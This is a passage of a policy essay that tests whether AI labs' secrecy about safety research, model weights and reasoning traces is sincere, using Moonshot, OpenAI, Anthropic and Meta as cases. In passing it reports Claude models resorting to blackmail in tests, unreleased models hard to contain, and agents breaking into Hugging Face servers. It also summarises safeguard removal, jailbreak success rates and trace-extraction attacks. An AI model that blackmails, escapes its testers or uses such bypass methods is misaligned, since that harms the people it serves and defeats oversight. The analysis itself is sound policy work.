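| The lab's own earlier releases | The lab once published the same thing and can't say what has changed | Models became more capable, or the lab learned of a new threat |
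| Rival labs with similar models | Rivals publish the item with no apparent harm | Rivals may be reckless, or may have better safeguards |

Comparing how a lab treats customers and outside researchers is usually most informative, because the same lab is deciding about the same material at the same time. Suppose a lab shows reasoning traces to a large customer but withholds them from a vetted researcher, citing the risk of misuse. If the researcher offers to accept the customer's contract and security rules, the remaining differences are mainly payment and what the researcher might publish, so the risk of misuse is then a hard way to explain a refusal.

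Comparing a lab with its rivals provides the weakest evidence about motive, because different people made the decisions. Such comparisons are more useful for testing a claim that disclosure is impossible or certain to cause harm. A lab's own earlier releases are better evidence of motive, but only if the outsider accounts for changes in what the models can do.

Outsiders should also compare how carefully the lab looked for danger in each paper, because unequal scrutiny can create a misleading record, as it did in *Flowers*. A lab might order a long review of possible misuse for a paper that criticises its product, and none for a paper that praises it. The first paper's file would then list real dangers and the second's would list none, so an outsider who compared only the files would conclude that the critical paper was riskier.

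These comparisons show less when a lab has made few decisions. The prosecutors in *Flowers* made the same choice 41 times out of 42, but a lab may have released only four or five comparable models, and two inconsistent decisions among them could easily be chance. Labs can also become consistent by withholding more, just as Apple could have responded to the judge's comparison by also showing its warning to people buying shoes. An outsider who wants more openness should therefore say which of the two cases the lab got right.

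### Safety research that labs don't publish

The comparison between flattering and embarrassing results is especially relevant to research on making AI safe, where the usual argument for secrecy is weakest. If a lab finds a better way to stop models from deceiving people, publishing it lets rivals make their models safer too, while keeping it secret mainly protects the lab's own customers.

Several people who have worked at the labs say that much of their safety research stays unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. He described work on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company publishes most of its research on catastrophic risks but does little of it. The researcher reported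 never meeting resistance to publishing this research, but another person who had worked there reported resistance on several projects.

Some accounts directly concern embarrassing results. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to get approval for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and required several staff members to approve them. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. Anthropic staff have described a freer system, in which the company weighs a paper's usefulness against the effort, the risk of misuse and the commercial cost.

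This evidence is weak because most of the accounts are anonymous, people who have left a company may be unusually critical of it, and nobody outside the labs has a list of what they decided not to publish. Labs also release some results that hurt them. Anthropic published tests in which its Claude models resorted to blackmail, and got hostile press coverage. That counts against the idea that Anthropic hides whatever embarrasses it, though the coverage also gave other labs a reason to withhold similar results.

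Cost and lack of time probably explain much of the unpublished work. An internal experiment may take a week, while a publishable paper may take several months, and OpenAI's researcher said that colleagues earn more credit for improving products than for writing papers. Some results are minor or inconclusive. Lawyers may also worry that a plaintiff will quote a preliminary finding. None of these explanations is a pretext. In most of the reported cases, the lab gave no public reason, so outsiders have none to test.

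Safety can also be a genuine reason to withhold safety research. A paper on getting past a model's safeguards may include instructions that others could follow. Some safety methods also make models more capable. Training on human ratings, for example, began partly as a way to make models follow people's intentions, and it made chatbots good enough to sell. Some people also worry that future models could learn from published papers how researchers test them. But these reasons apply to particular papers, and a lab can often publish the finding without the instructions.

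To see how to allow for such differences, suppose that Alder, the imaginary lab, has finished 40 safety studies, of which 20 are flattering and 20 are embarrassing. It has published 16 of the flattering studies and only 8 of the embarrassing ones, and says it withholds a study only when the contents are dangerous. A reviewer reads all 40 and sorts them by whether they contain something an attacker could use.

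| Studies | Flattering: published | Embarrassing: published |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Nothing useful to an attacker | 16 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Something useful to an attacker | 0 of 4 | 0 of 12 |

Alder's explanation now fits every study. Alder published all the harmless ones and none of the dangerous ones, and the overall gap arose because embarrassing studies more often describe a working attack. If Alder had instead published only three of the eight harmless embarrassing studies, danger could not explain why it withheld the other five.

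The time needed to prepare a release might still explain those five, because staff may check bad news more thoroughly before they release it. The reviewer can test this by looking only at finished drafts. Once researchers have written and checked a paper, posting it takes little time, so a lab that regularly stops finished papers with embarrassing results needs a better explanation than lack of time. The dates of drafts and requests for approval would show how far each paper had got.

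No outsider can make this table for a real lab today, but a regulator or an invited reviewer could ask the lab for the underlying list of studies. For each completed safety study, the lab would give the subject, the main result, the date of the last draft, the publication decision and who made it. The person who sorts the studies by danger should not know which ones the lab published, because knowing this could easily influence the sorting.

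## Withheld weights and unreleased models: does secrecy reduce the danger?

Outsiders can ask whether a lab's secrecy reduces the danger the lab describes. If a lab withholds a model's weights because criminals might misuse them, withholding them should make misuse harder. A poor match between a measure and its stated aim suggests pretext, since people who want to reduce a danger usually notice when their precaution has no effect on it. This is weak evidence by itself, because frightened people also adopt useless precautions. A good match is also weak evidence of sincerity, because a lab that cares only about revenue may adopt an effective precaution by accident.

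### Four questions about fit

- Would disclosure add danger beyond what people can already do without it?
- Does the secrecy also cover harmless material?
- Could the same harm still happen by another route?
- Would a milder measure work about as well?

Researchers call the added danger marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess it in a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models. The analyst starts with a specific threat, such as a criminal writing fraudulent emails, and works out how common the problem already is and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make it worse, and asks how hard the added harm would be to stop. Many studies of misuse had skipped the comparison. They showed, for example, that people could get a description of a dangerous virus from a model, but not that they could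 learn more from it than from a web search.

How much danger a new open model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. The fairest comparison is usually with other open models, because someone who wants to break into a computer needs a tool that will carry out the request. A closed model may be better at hacking, but it's a poor substitute if it blocks the request and its maker bans the user. Ten releases in a row can each add only slightly to what was available the month before and together add a great deal, so outsiders should also compare each new model with those available at a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

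A lab can remove a few dangerous sentences from a report and publish the rest, but it can't redact model weights this way. Withholding harmless material along with the dangerous is therefore weaker evidence of pretext for weights than for documents, unless the lab withholds even small, old models that could hardly hurt anyone. Withholding weights still leaves other routes to harm, including theft, a rival's open model, prompts that get past a closed model's safeguards, and distillation. As in antitrust cases, a critic who says a milder measure would be enough should have to name one.

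### The case for keeping weights closed

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, describes the controls a company permanently loses when it publishes a model's weights. While the model runs only on computers the company controls, its staff can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the filters after somebody defeats them, and withdraw the model.

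Stripping the safeguards from an open model is also cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed them from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. The modified model refused about 1 per cent of harmful requests.

Attackers often don't need to go even that far. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which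 makes GLM, so this isn't a neutral test. But AISI met little more resistance from another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a hacking task, the testers just tried again.

Developers also cannot repair an open model as they would ordinary software. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Can Open Be Too Open?* and conclude that cheap methods of removing a fault from a language model are not robust, and that a robust repair would probably require expensive retraining. Even after a repair, people could keep using the old copy.

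A lab that wrongly withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, so caution makes sense with a new and unusually capable model. But this doesn't justify permanent secrecy, because a lab can say of any model, however old, that someone might yet discover a danger in it. A sincere lab should be able to say what it still needs to find out before it can decide whether to release the weights.

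Secrecy also has drawbacks beyond the loss of private use and adaptation. AISI notes that no supplier can change or discontinue an open model that people already depend on, and that some of its own safety research requires access to weights.

### Taking the dangerous skill out

Withholding a whole model would be hard to defend if the lab could remove the dangerous skill and publish the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this with biology. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models learned little about the subject but did about as well as the others on general tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text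 related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose dangerous knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

OpenAI ran a different experiment before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of open models that anyone could already download. This experiment measures marginal risk directly. A lab could run the same experiment on a model it withholds and show the results to a regulator.

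The Chinese lab Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking skills from its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during later training. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the model's trial-and-error training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

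Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained on the full data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version 81 per cent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

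The extra training had therefore added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the material reversed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The removal helped somewhat, since the released model fails twice as often as the uncut one, but it still succeeds four times in five. Hacking may be harder to remove than dangerous biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming, and Moonshot wanted the model to program well. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on a coding test where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. Maier doesn't mention any attempt to train the missing skill back in, which could make the lasting effect of the removal even smaller.

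Moonshot justified the release partly by saying that open weights should not extend the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, an open lab could release any skill, however dangerous, once closed labs had sold it for three months. A stronger reason for the release is that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so a criminal who downloaded K3.1 Pro gained little that DeepSeek had not already offered. But Moonshot designed and ran that test. The independent study by British and American government testers, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only the weaker K3, which it found well behind the best closed models.

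These results support a closed lab's claim that it can't separate hacking from the rest of its model, but they support it less if the lab has never tried. Moonshot has shown that a company can train both versions and publish the difference.

### What a few months can buy

Withholding weights protects people only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

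The gap is wider for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months older.

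The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. An outsider should use the figure for the danger the lab has named, and be suspicious of anyone who quotes only the most convenient one.

The table shows what defenders could do with the time. The durations are invented but plausible. In both examples, defenders use a closed model to look for flaws from the day it comes out.

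| Step | Web browser | Hospital scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 14 days | 14 days |
| Write and test a fix | 21 days | 60 days |
| Ship the fix | 7 days | 30 days |
| Owners install it | 14 days | 180 days |
| Total | 56 days | 284 days |

A gap of six and a half months is about 198 days. The browser's users would be safe 142 days before an equally capable open model appeared, while the hospitals would still need another 86 days after it appeared. With a gap of only 93 days, the browser's users would be safe with 37 days to spare. So a delay can be very valuable for software that updates itself and nearly useless for machines that hospitals rarely update. A delay also helps much less if the lab lets no defender use the model, because the public is then exposed to the danger for fewer months but nobody is better prepared when it arrives.

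Patching is also risky, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole experiment. An attacker could read files on a visitor's computer once the visitor loaded a web page. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, and the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The browser in the table takes a week to ship its fix. If the fix is public during that week, an attacker who takes two days to build an attack could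 have five days to use it.

A delay of a few months can't justify every kind of secrecy. It is far too short to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone, so a lab that fears a biological attack needs a different argument, perhaps that each month of delay is a month without the risk. A temporary advantage also can't justify permanent secrecy. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights closed for years after other companies had released stronger models, when fear of misuse could hardly explain it. OpenAI may have had other good reasons, such as personal information in the training data, and it may also have worried about copyright claims or seen no benefit in preparing a release. Old models are useful to outsiders because the danger has largely gone, so any remaining secrecy must have some other cause.

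### GPT-2: a short delay and a small danger

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a version less than a tenth as large, then two mid-sized ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating GPT-2's danger. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Nvidia and Caltech, accused it of spreading fear and making the research harder to reproduce. OpenAI had already admitted in its announcement that it was not sure withholding the model was right. But it thought the field would eventually need rules about what to publish, and that a delay would give researchers more time to discuss such systems. This second stated reason didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

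In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's partners at Cornell had also measured how credible people found the model's articles. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next smaller one, which anyone could already download, scored 6.72. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

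OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but its conduct looks like a mistake rather than a pretext. It chose a milder measure than full secrecy, studied the risk it had described, and released the full model when the evidence was reassuring. By then Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion, so OpenAI had more commercial reason for secrecy in November than in February. It may well have enjoyed the publicity, but it had that in the first week, so a desire for headlines alone wouldn't explain the research and releases that followed.

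The delay may have been reasonable even though no disaster followed the release. Nobody knew in February how people would use the model, and OpenAI could not have taken it back once it was out.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a good reason with an end date

Anthropic withheld far more in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability soon and wanted to give people who defend important software a head start. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

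Some critics doubted that Mythos was so special. The security company AISLE reported that small open models could spot several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised when given the right piece of code. That is much easier than searching an entire program and then building the attack. Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve such an expensive model to everyone. In June, Risky Business's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that progress in open models had made the dispute about who should have access irrelevant.

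The marginal risk in April was probably real. AISI, which has no product to sell, ranked the gains in hacking ability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest it had recorded. Anthropic's partners included Google and Microsoft, which is evidence against a purely competitive motive, although those companies could only use the model and didn't get its weights. The critics' argument about alternatives is stronger. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards in the same month, so Anthropic could perhaps have done something similar. Whether that would have been safe depends on how well the safeguards worked, and the two companies may have disagreed about that in good faith.

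Four months later, in August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with comparable abilities "have now arrived". Labs rarely state so clearly that the main reason for one of their restrictions has weakened. If Anthropic still restricts Mythos Preview, outsiders should ask for the current reason and record it with the new date.

The release of GLM-5.3 was also close to a test of Anthropic's warning. The analyst Nathan Lambert argued in early October that very little had gone wrong, so the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. Later that month, companies disclosed many serious vulnerabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period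 of repairs.

Neither the quiet September nor the busy October shows whether secrecy reduced the danger. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent four months fixing flaws with Mythos, so a calm month afterwards may show that the delay worked. A wave of disclosures can also mean that defenders, rather than criminals, are finding more flaws. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many of the flaws fixed by Glasswing's partners GLM-5.3 could have found and exploited. Somebody could test this by running GLM-5.3 on versions of the programs from before the fixes.

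### Meta: general fears and particular models

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public. Björkegren notes that Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, but released Llama 2 openly that July. The leak shows why sending weights to vetted people is a risky compromise. One careless recipient can make the weights public, whereas a company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it.

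In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer because more people could examine them. He also said that releasing them cost Meta little, since selling access to AI was not its business model. On 30 July 2025 he wrote in a public letter that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. Journalists took this as a retreat from openness, but Meta replied that its position had not changed and that it would continue to train both open and closed models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing the model's weights, and said that it hoped to open later versions.

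The safety reason does not explain this change well. Meta may sincerely worry about superintelligence, but it had no superintelligent model in 2025. Chinese labs had already released open models at least as capable as Meta's best, so withholding a similar one would have protected hardly anyone. On the day of the letter, Zuckerberg also gave investors a motive that the letter left out. He said that some models had become so large that few outsiders could run them, and that publishing them might mainly help competitors.

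That makes the letter incomplete, but it doesn't make safety a pretext, because Zuckerberg also raised safety with the investors. Showing a pretext would require evidence that safety played no part in Meta's decision about a particular model. In February 2025 Meta published a framework under which it would withhold a model that gave significant help to someone planning a catastrophic biological or computer attack. Outsiders can ask whether Muse Spark reached that level in Meta's tests, and whether open models from the same time would have reached it too. If Muse Spark fell short, Meta would need another reason for withholding the weights.

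### When a lab's own staff are afraid

Some of the best recent evidence of sincere fear comes from employees. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to stop training new models entirely, which would be unlikely to increase their employers' revenue.

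This makes it less likely that talk of danger is only a press office's cover story. But the sources are anonymous, and "many" employees could mean a large minority or a few dozen people. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, so the employees' sincerity doesn't show that the executives are sincere. Sacrifices by the companies are better evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An outsider could check when those delays happened and whether a shortage of computers would explain them just as well.

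Publishing a model's weights would let criminals use it, but much of the danger the employees described comes from models that deceive or escape the people testing them. Refusing to release such a model does little to reduce that danger if the lab still runs it every day. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, for example, were running in OpenAI's own tests.

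A lab that withholds a model because it fears the model is dangerous should also restrict its own use of it. That would mean giving up a competitive advantage, because an unreleased model can write code, do research and help train the next one while competitors have nothing comparable. If the lab limits which staff can use the model, keeps it off the internet and forgoes some of that work, its conduct is consistent with that fear. If it withholds the model from the public while using it for everything in-house, the fear may still be real, but it explains only part of the lab's conduct.

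## Hidden reasoning traces: does secrecy reduce the danger?

Most leading labs that keep their models' weights private sell the models' answers without showing customers the full reasoning traces, usually providing summaries instead. Whether hiding the traces makes anyone safer depends on the danger, and labs have cited several since 2024.

### The reasons and their dates

- September 2024. OpenAI hid o1's traces after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for misbehaviour. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so it would not train the traces to follow its content rules. It also did not want users to see such untrained text.
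- February 2025. Anthropic showed the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in full, as an experiment. It warned that attackers could study them to get round the safeguards. It also speculated that a model might hide some of its thoughts if it learned that people would read them.
- May 2025. Anthropic and Google both switched to summaries. Anthropic's documentation gave the prevention of misuse as a reason. Google, which had let developers read Gemini's traces, wrote that a more structured format would make the model's thinking easier to understand and debug.
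- February 2026. Google called attempts to copy Gemini by distillation intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warned that copies would probably lack safeguards and that authoritarian governments could use them for surveillance and cyberattacks. Anthropic added that copying lets competitors catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost.
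- November 2026. OpenAI argued that exact traces pass on dangerous skills, particularly in hacking. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), describes OpenAI's evidence in detail and notes that the company also counts the infringement of intellectual property among the harms.

OpenAI has shifted the emphasis of its case for hiding reasoning traces from monitoring and competition to the spread of dangerous skills. Part of that shift follows changes in the facts that could lead a company to sincerely adopt a new reason. When OpenAI released o1, it rated the model's hacking risk as low based on its own tests. By 2026 the best models could find and attack flaws in real software, and Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese labs conducted through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

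OpenAI was already hiding its models' reasoning traces before the models were very good at hacking, so the danger of hacking can only help explain why it kept hiding them.

### What a copier learns from a trace

To distil a model, a copier shows a second model, called the student, a question followed by the first model's text. The copier then adjusts the student's weights to make each word of that text more probable, given the words before it.

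Suppose a model is asked to find a flaw in a program. Its final answer names the faulty line. Its trace also records which parts it flagged as possible causes, how it tested them, and why it abandoned two wrong guesses. A student model trained on traces practises this method step by step instead of having to work it out from answers alone. A summary might mention the two wrong guesses but omit the tests that ruled them out.

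Traces also help with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A student model that never succeeds has little to learn from, but imitating good traces can help it start succeeding, and the rewards can then improve it further.

Copying a model's reasoning may not take many traces. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions and reasoning traces from a Google model, which still showed its traces at the time. The trained model beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, at competition mathematics. Less than four months later Google replaced Gemini's traces with summaries. Google did not give copying as a reason, so the timing is only suggestive.

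Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as standard practice in the industry, and the use of closed models for it as a long-standing grey area. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers its own customers distillation tools. In September 2026, after three US security agencies warned about copying by Chinese companies, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The labs object to unauthorised copying, and they have both safety and commercial reasons to do so.

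### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI tested whether hiding exact traces limits the spread of hacking skill. It gave programming and defensive security tasks to a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September 2026. It then trained two copies of a student model, one on the summaries that customers can see and the other on the exact traces. Both copies then got a light round of reinforcement learning.

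OpenAI gave the students two security tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. The table gives the scores, in per cent, that 日本時事新聞 reports. The budget is the amount of text a student could write while working. It was about 520,000 tokens at the largest setting and 16,000 at the small one.

| Test and condition | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
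|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after it, largest budget | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after it, small budget | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after it, largest budget | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces scored 9.8 points higher on one test and 7.8 points higher on the other than the student trained on summaries. This supports OpenAI's claim that exact traces pass on dangerous skill. With the small budget, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because the one trained on exact traces had learned to reason at length and reached the limit before finishing. A serious attacker would probably use the larger budget, so the small-budget result doesn't help OpenAI's critics much.

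After reinforcement learning, however, the student that had learned from summaries still reached 73 per cent of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80 per cent on SEC-bench Pro. Its SEC-bench Pro score had been almost zero before this light round of further training. Replacing traces with summaries therefore makes copying less effective, but a copier with time and computing power can make up some of the difference. To measure how much of the gain came from copying, OpenAI would also need a third student that got the same reinforcement learning but no text from the larger model.

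Hiding traces protects nothing if people can get the model to reveal them. OpenAI also tested this, using six models to try to extract protected reasoning with only the information an outside user would have. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier question succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra as first released, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. For the reasoning behind the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

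10,000 attempts would produce about 5,400 successes at the higher of the two rates for earlier questions, and about 20 at the lower. Twenty traces are of little use to someone who needs at least a thousand. Real attackers would do better than this, because they would repeat whatever worked. Even so, OpenAI has made large-scale theft much harder. The fact that it measured its defences is some evidence that safety was more than a talking point, though a lab worried only about rivals would also have had strong reason to measure them.

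### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards between the two measurements, so the fall from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun adding some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, so it could publish a cleaner comparison of that model before and after they were added.

OpenAI also gave no figure for how often the new safeguards block legitimate requests. A model that refused every question about its own reasoning would score very well on the extraction test but be useless to many customers. Anthropic, which announced similar defences in October 2026, reported a rate of mistaken blocks below 0.1 per cent.

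Developers face other problems. If a developer edits or shortens the earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI's system now discards the reasoning that followed, and the model has to redo it. That takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. Anthropic required some developers to rewrite their software too, and it charges for requests that its safeguards block.

The experiment covered two related subjects, programming and defensive security, so it can't show whether traces about tax law would make a student better at hacking. OpenAI also did not compare new traces with old ones. It plans further tests with other students and other training methods.

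On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped a coordinated attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models. It attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI offered no technical evidence for that attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

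A claim sheet would have blank entries for the danger and its causal path. The reason is plausible, since a company that explains how it identifies attackers helps them avoid detection next time. But OpenAI could probably have named the general kinds of evidence it used, as Anthropic did in February when it accused Moonshot and two other labs and cited evidence such as internet addresses and shared payment methods.

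### The same secret protects safety and sales

Anthropic has run an experiment like OpenAI's, but on ordinary programming. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on a Chinese financial news site, a student model trained on the exact traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of routine software repairs, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 per cent. The 8.6-point gap falls between the two gaps that OpenAI measured for hacking.

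The two companies used different models and tests, so the match is rough. It still shows why outsiders can't infer a lab's motive for hiding traces from evidence that hiding them works. Hiding a trace withholds both the hacking skill that labs fear and the ordinary programming skill that they sell, so executives concerned only with safety or only with sales could have commissioned the experiment and welcomed its result.

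The campaigns that Anthropic described in February mostly targeted coding, reasoning and software tool use. Customers pay for these skills, but coding also overlaps with hacking, as Moonshot found when it tried to remove hacking ability while keeping coding ability.

Anthropic's own losses are a little more informative. According to 许, the company said it had given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers, paying customers who had bought trillions of tokens. It argued that the incentives in its industry favour doing nothing. The lost revenue suggests that Anthropic wasn't acting only for short-term income, but it could still have been protecting its long-term income, because a rival that has copied Claude could take far more revenue than a distiller pays in fees.

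The labs' contracts help distinguish safety motives from commercial ones better than their experiments do. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated the Chinese copying as a breach of their terms of service because the copies would compete with their products. OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect on the day it published its experiment, forbid customers to use its models or their output to build a substitute for those models. The rule is based on competition rather than safety, since it would bar a rival with excellent safeguards but not a careless company whose product did not compete with OpenAI's.

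This is strong evidence that competition is one of OpenAI's motives, which OpenAI had already admitted in 2024. It is not evidence against a safety motive, because the same policies forbid everyone, not only competitors, from extracting protected reasoning.

### Tests that could separate the motives

An outsider needs cases in which a trace is dangerous or commercially valuable, but not both. The most obvious are traces about harmless subjects, such as a sonnet or a tenancy agreement. Labs hide these too, although nobody could learn to attack a computer from them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI answers that traces of permitted work can teach skills that go beyond that work if a copier collects enough of them. The experiment supports this for defensive security, which is closely related to attack, but not for poetry.

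A lab could also have innocent reasons for a blanket rule. It takes less work than sorting traces by subject, and a sorting mistake could release something dangerous. But labs already use automatic filters to detect requests about biological weapons, so they have much of the technology they would need for sorting. OpenAI published several complete traces in its 2024 announcement, including one about a crossword, so it evidently saw no harm in showing a few.

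Someone could settle much of this by training one more student model on thousands of exact traces about law, accounting and literature, then giving it the same hacking tests. If it improved as much as the students in OpenAI's experiment, the blanket rule would have a good safety justification. If it did not, fear of hacking could not explain why labs hide traces on those subjects, and they would need to cite monitoring, competition or cost instead.

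Some vetted researchers already get the traces, as METR did for GPT-5. A lab with sincere safety concerns would offer this access, but so could a lab worried about competitors, because METR sells no competing model. The access is better evidence that embarrassment isn't the main motive, since a lab embarrassed by its traces would be unlikely to show them to people who write critical reports. This evidence is limited because the labs choose who gets access.

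A request would be more demanding if it came from academics who build open models themselves. They could read the traces on the lab's own computer and take no copies. Distillation and misuse would then pose little risk, so a refusal would suggest that the lab was worried about cost, liability or embarrassment.

Customers who want traces for auditing can use O'Shei's safety argument for disclosure. When Anthropic introduced summaries in May 2025, it told customers who needed the full traces for advanced work on their prompts to contact its sales team. This exception shows that Anthropic found it acceptable for some paying customers to read the traces. It does not prove that the summaries were a commercial measure, because a known customer with a contract is less likely to misuse traces than an anonymous one. An auditor could ask for the same access, promise not to train on the text, and see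 whether the lab's questions concern security or competition.

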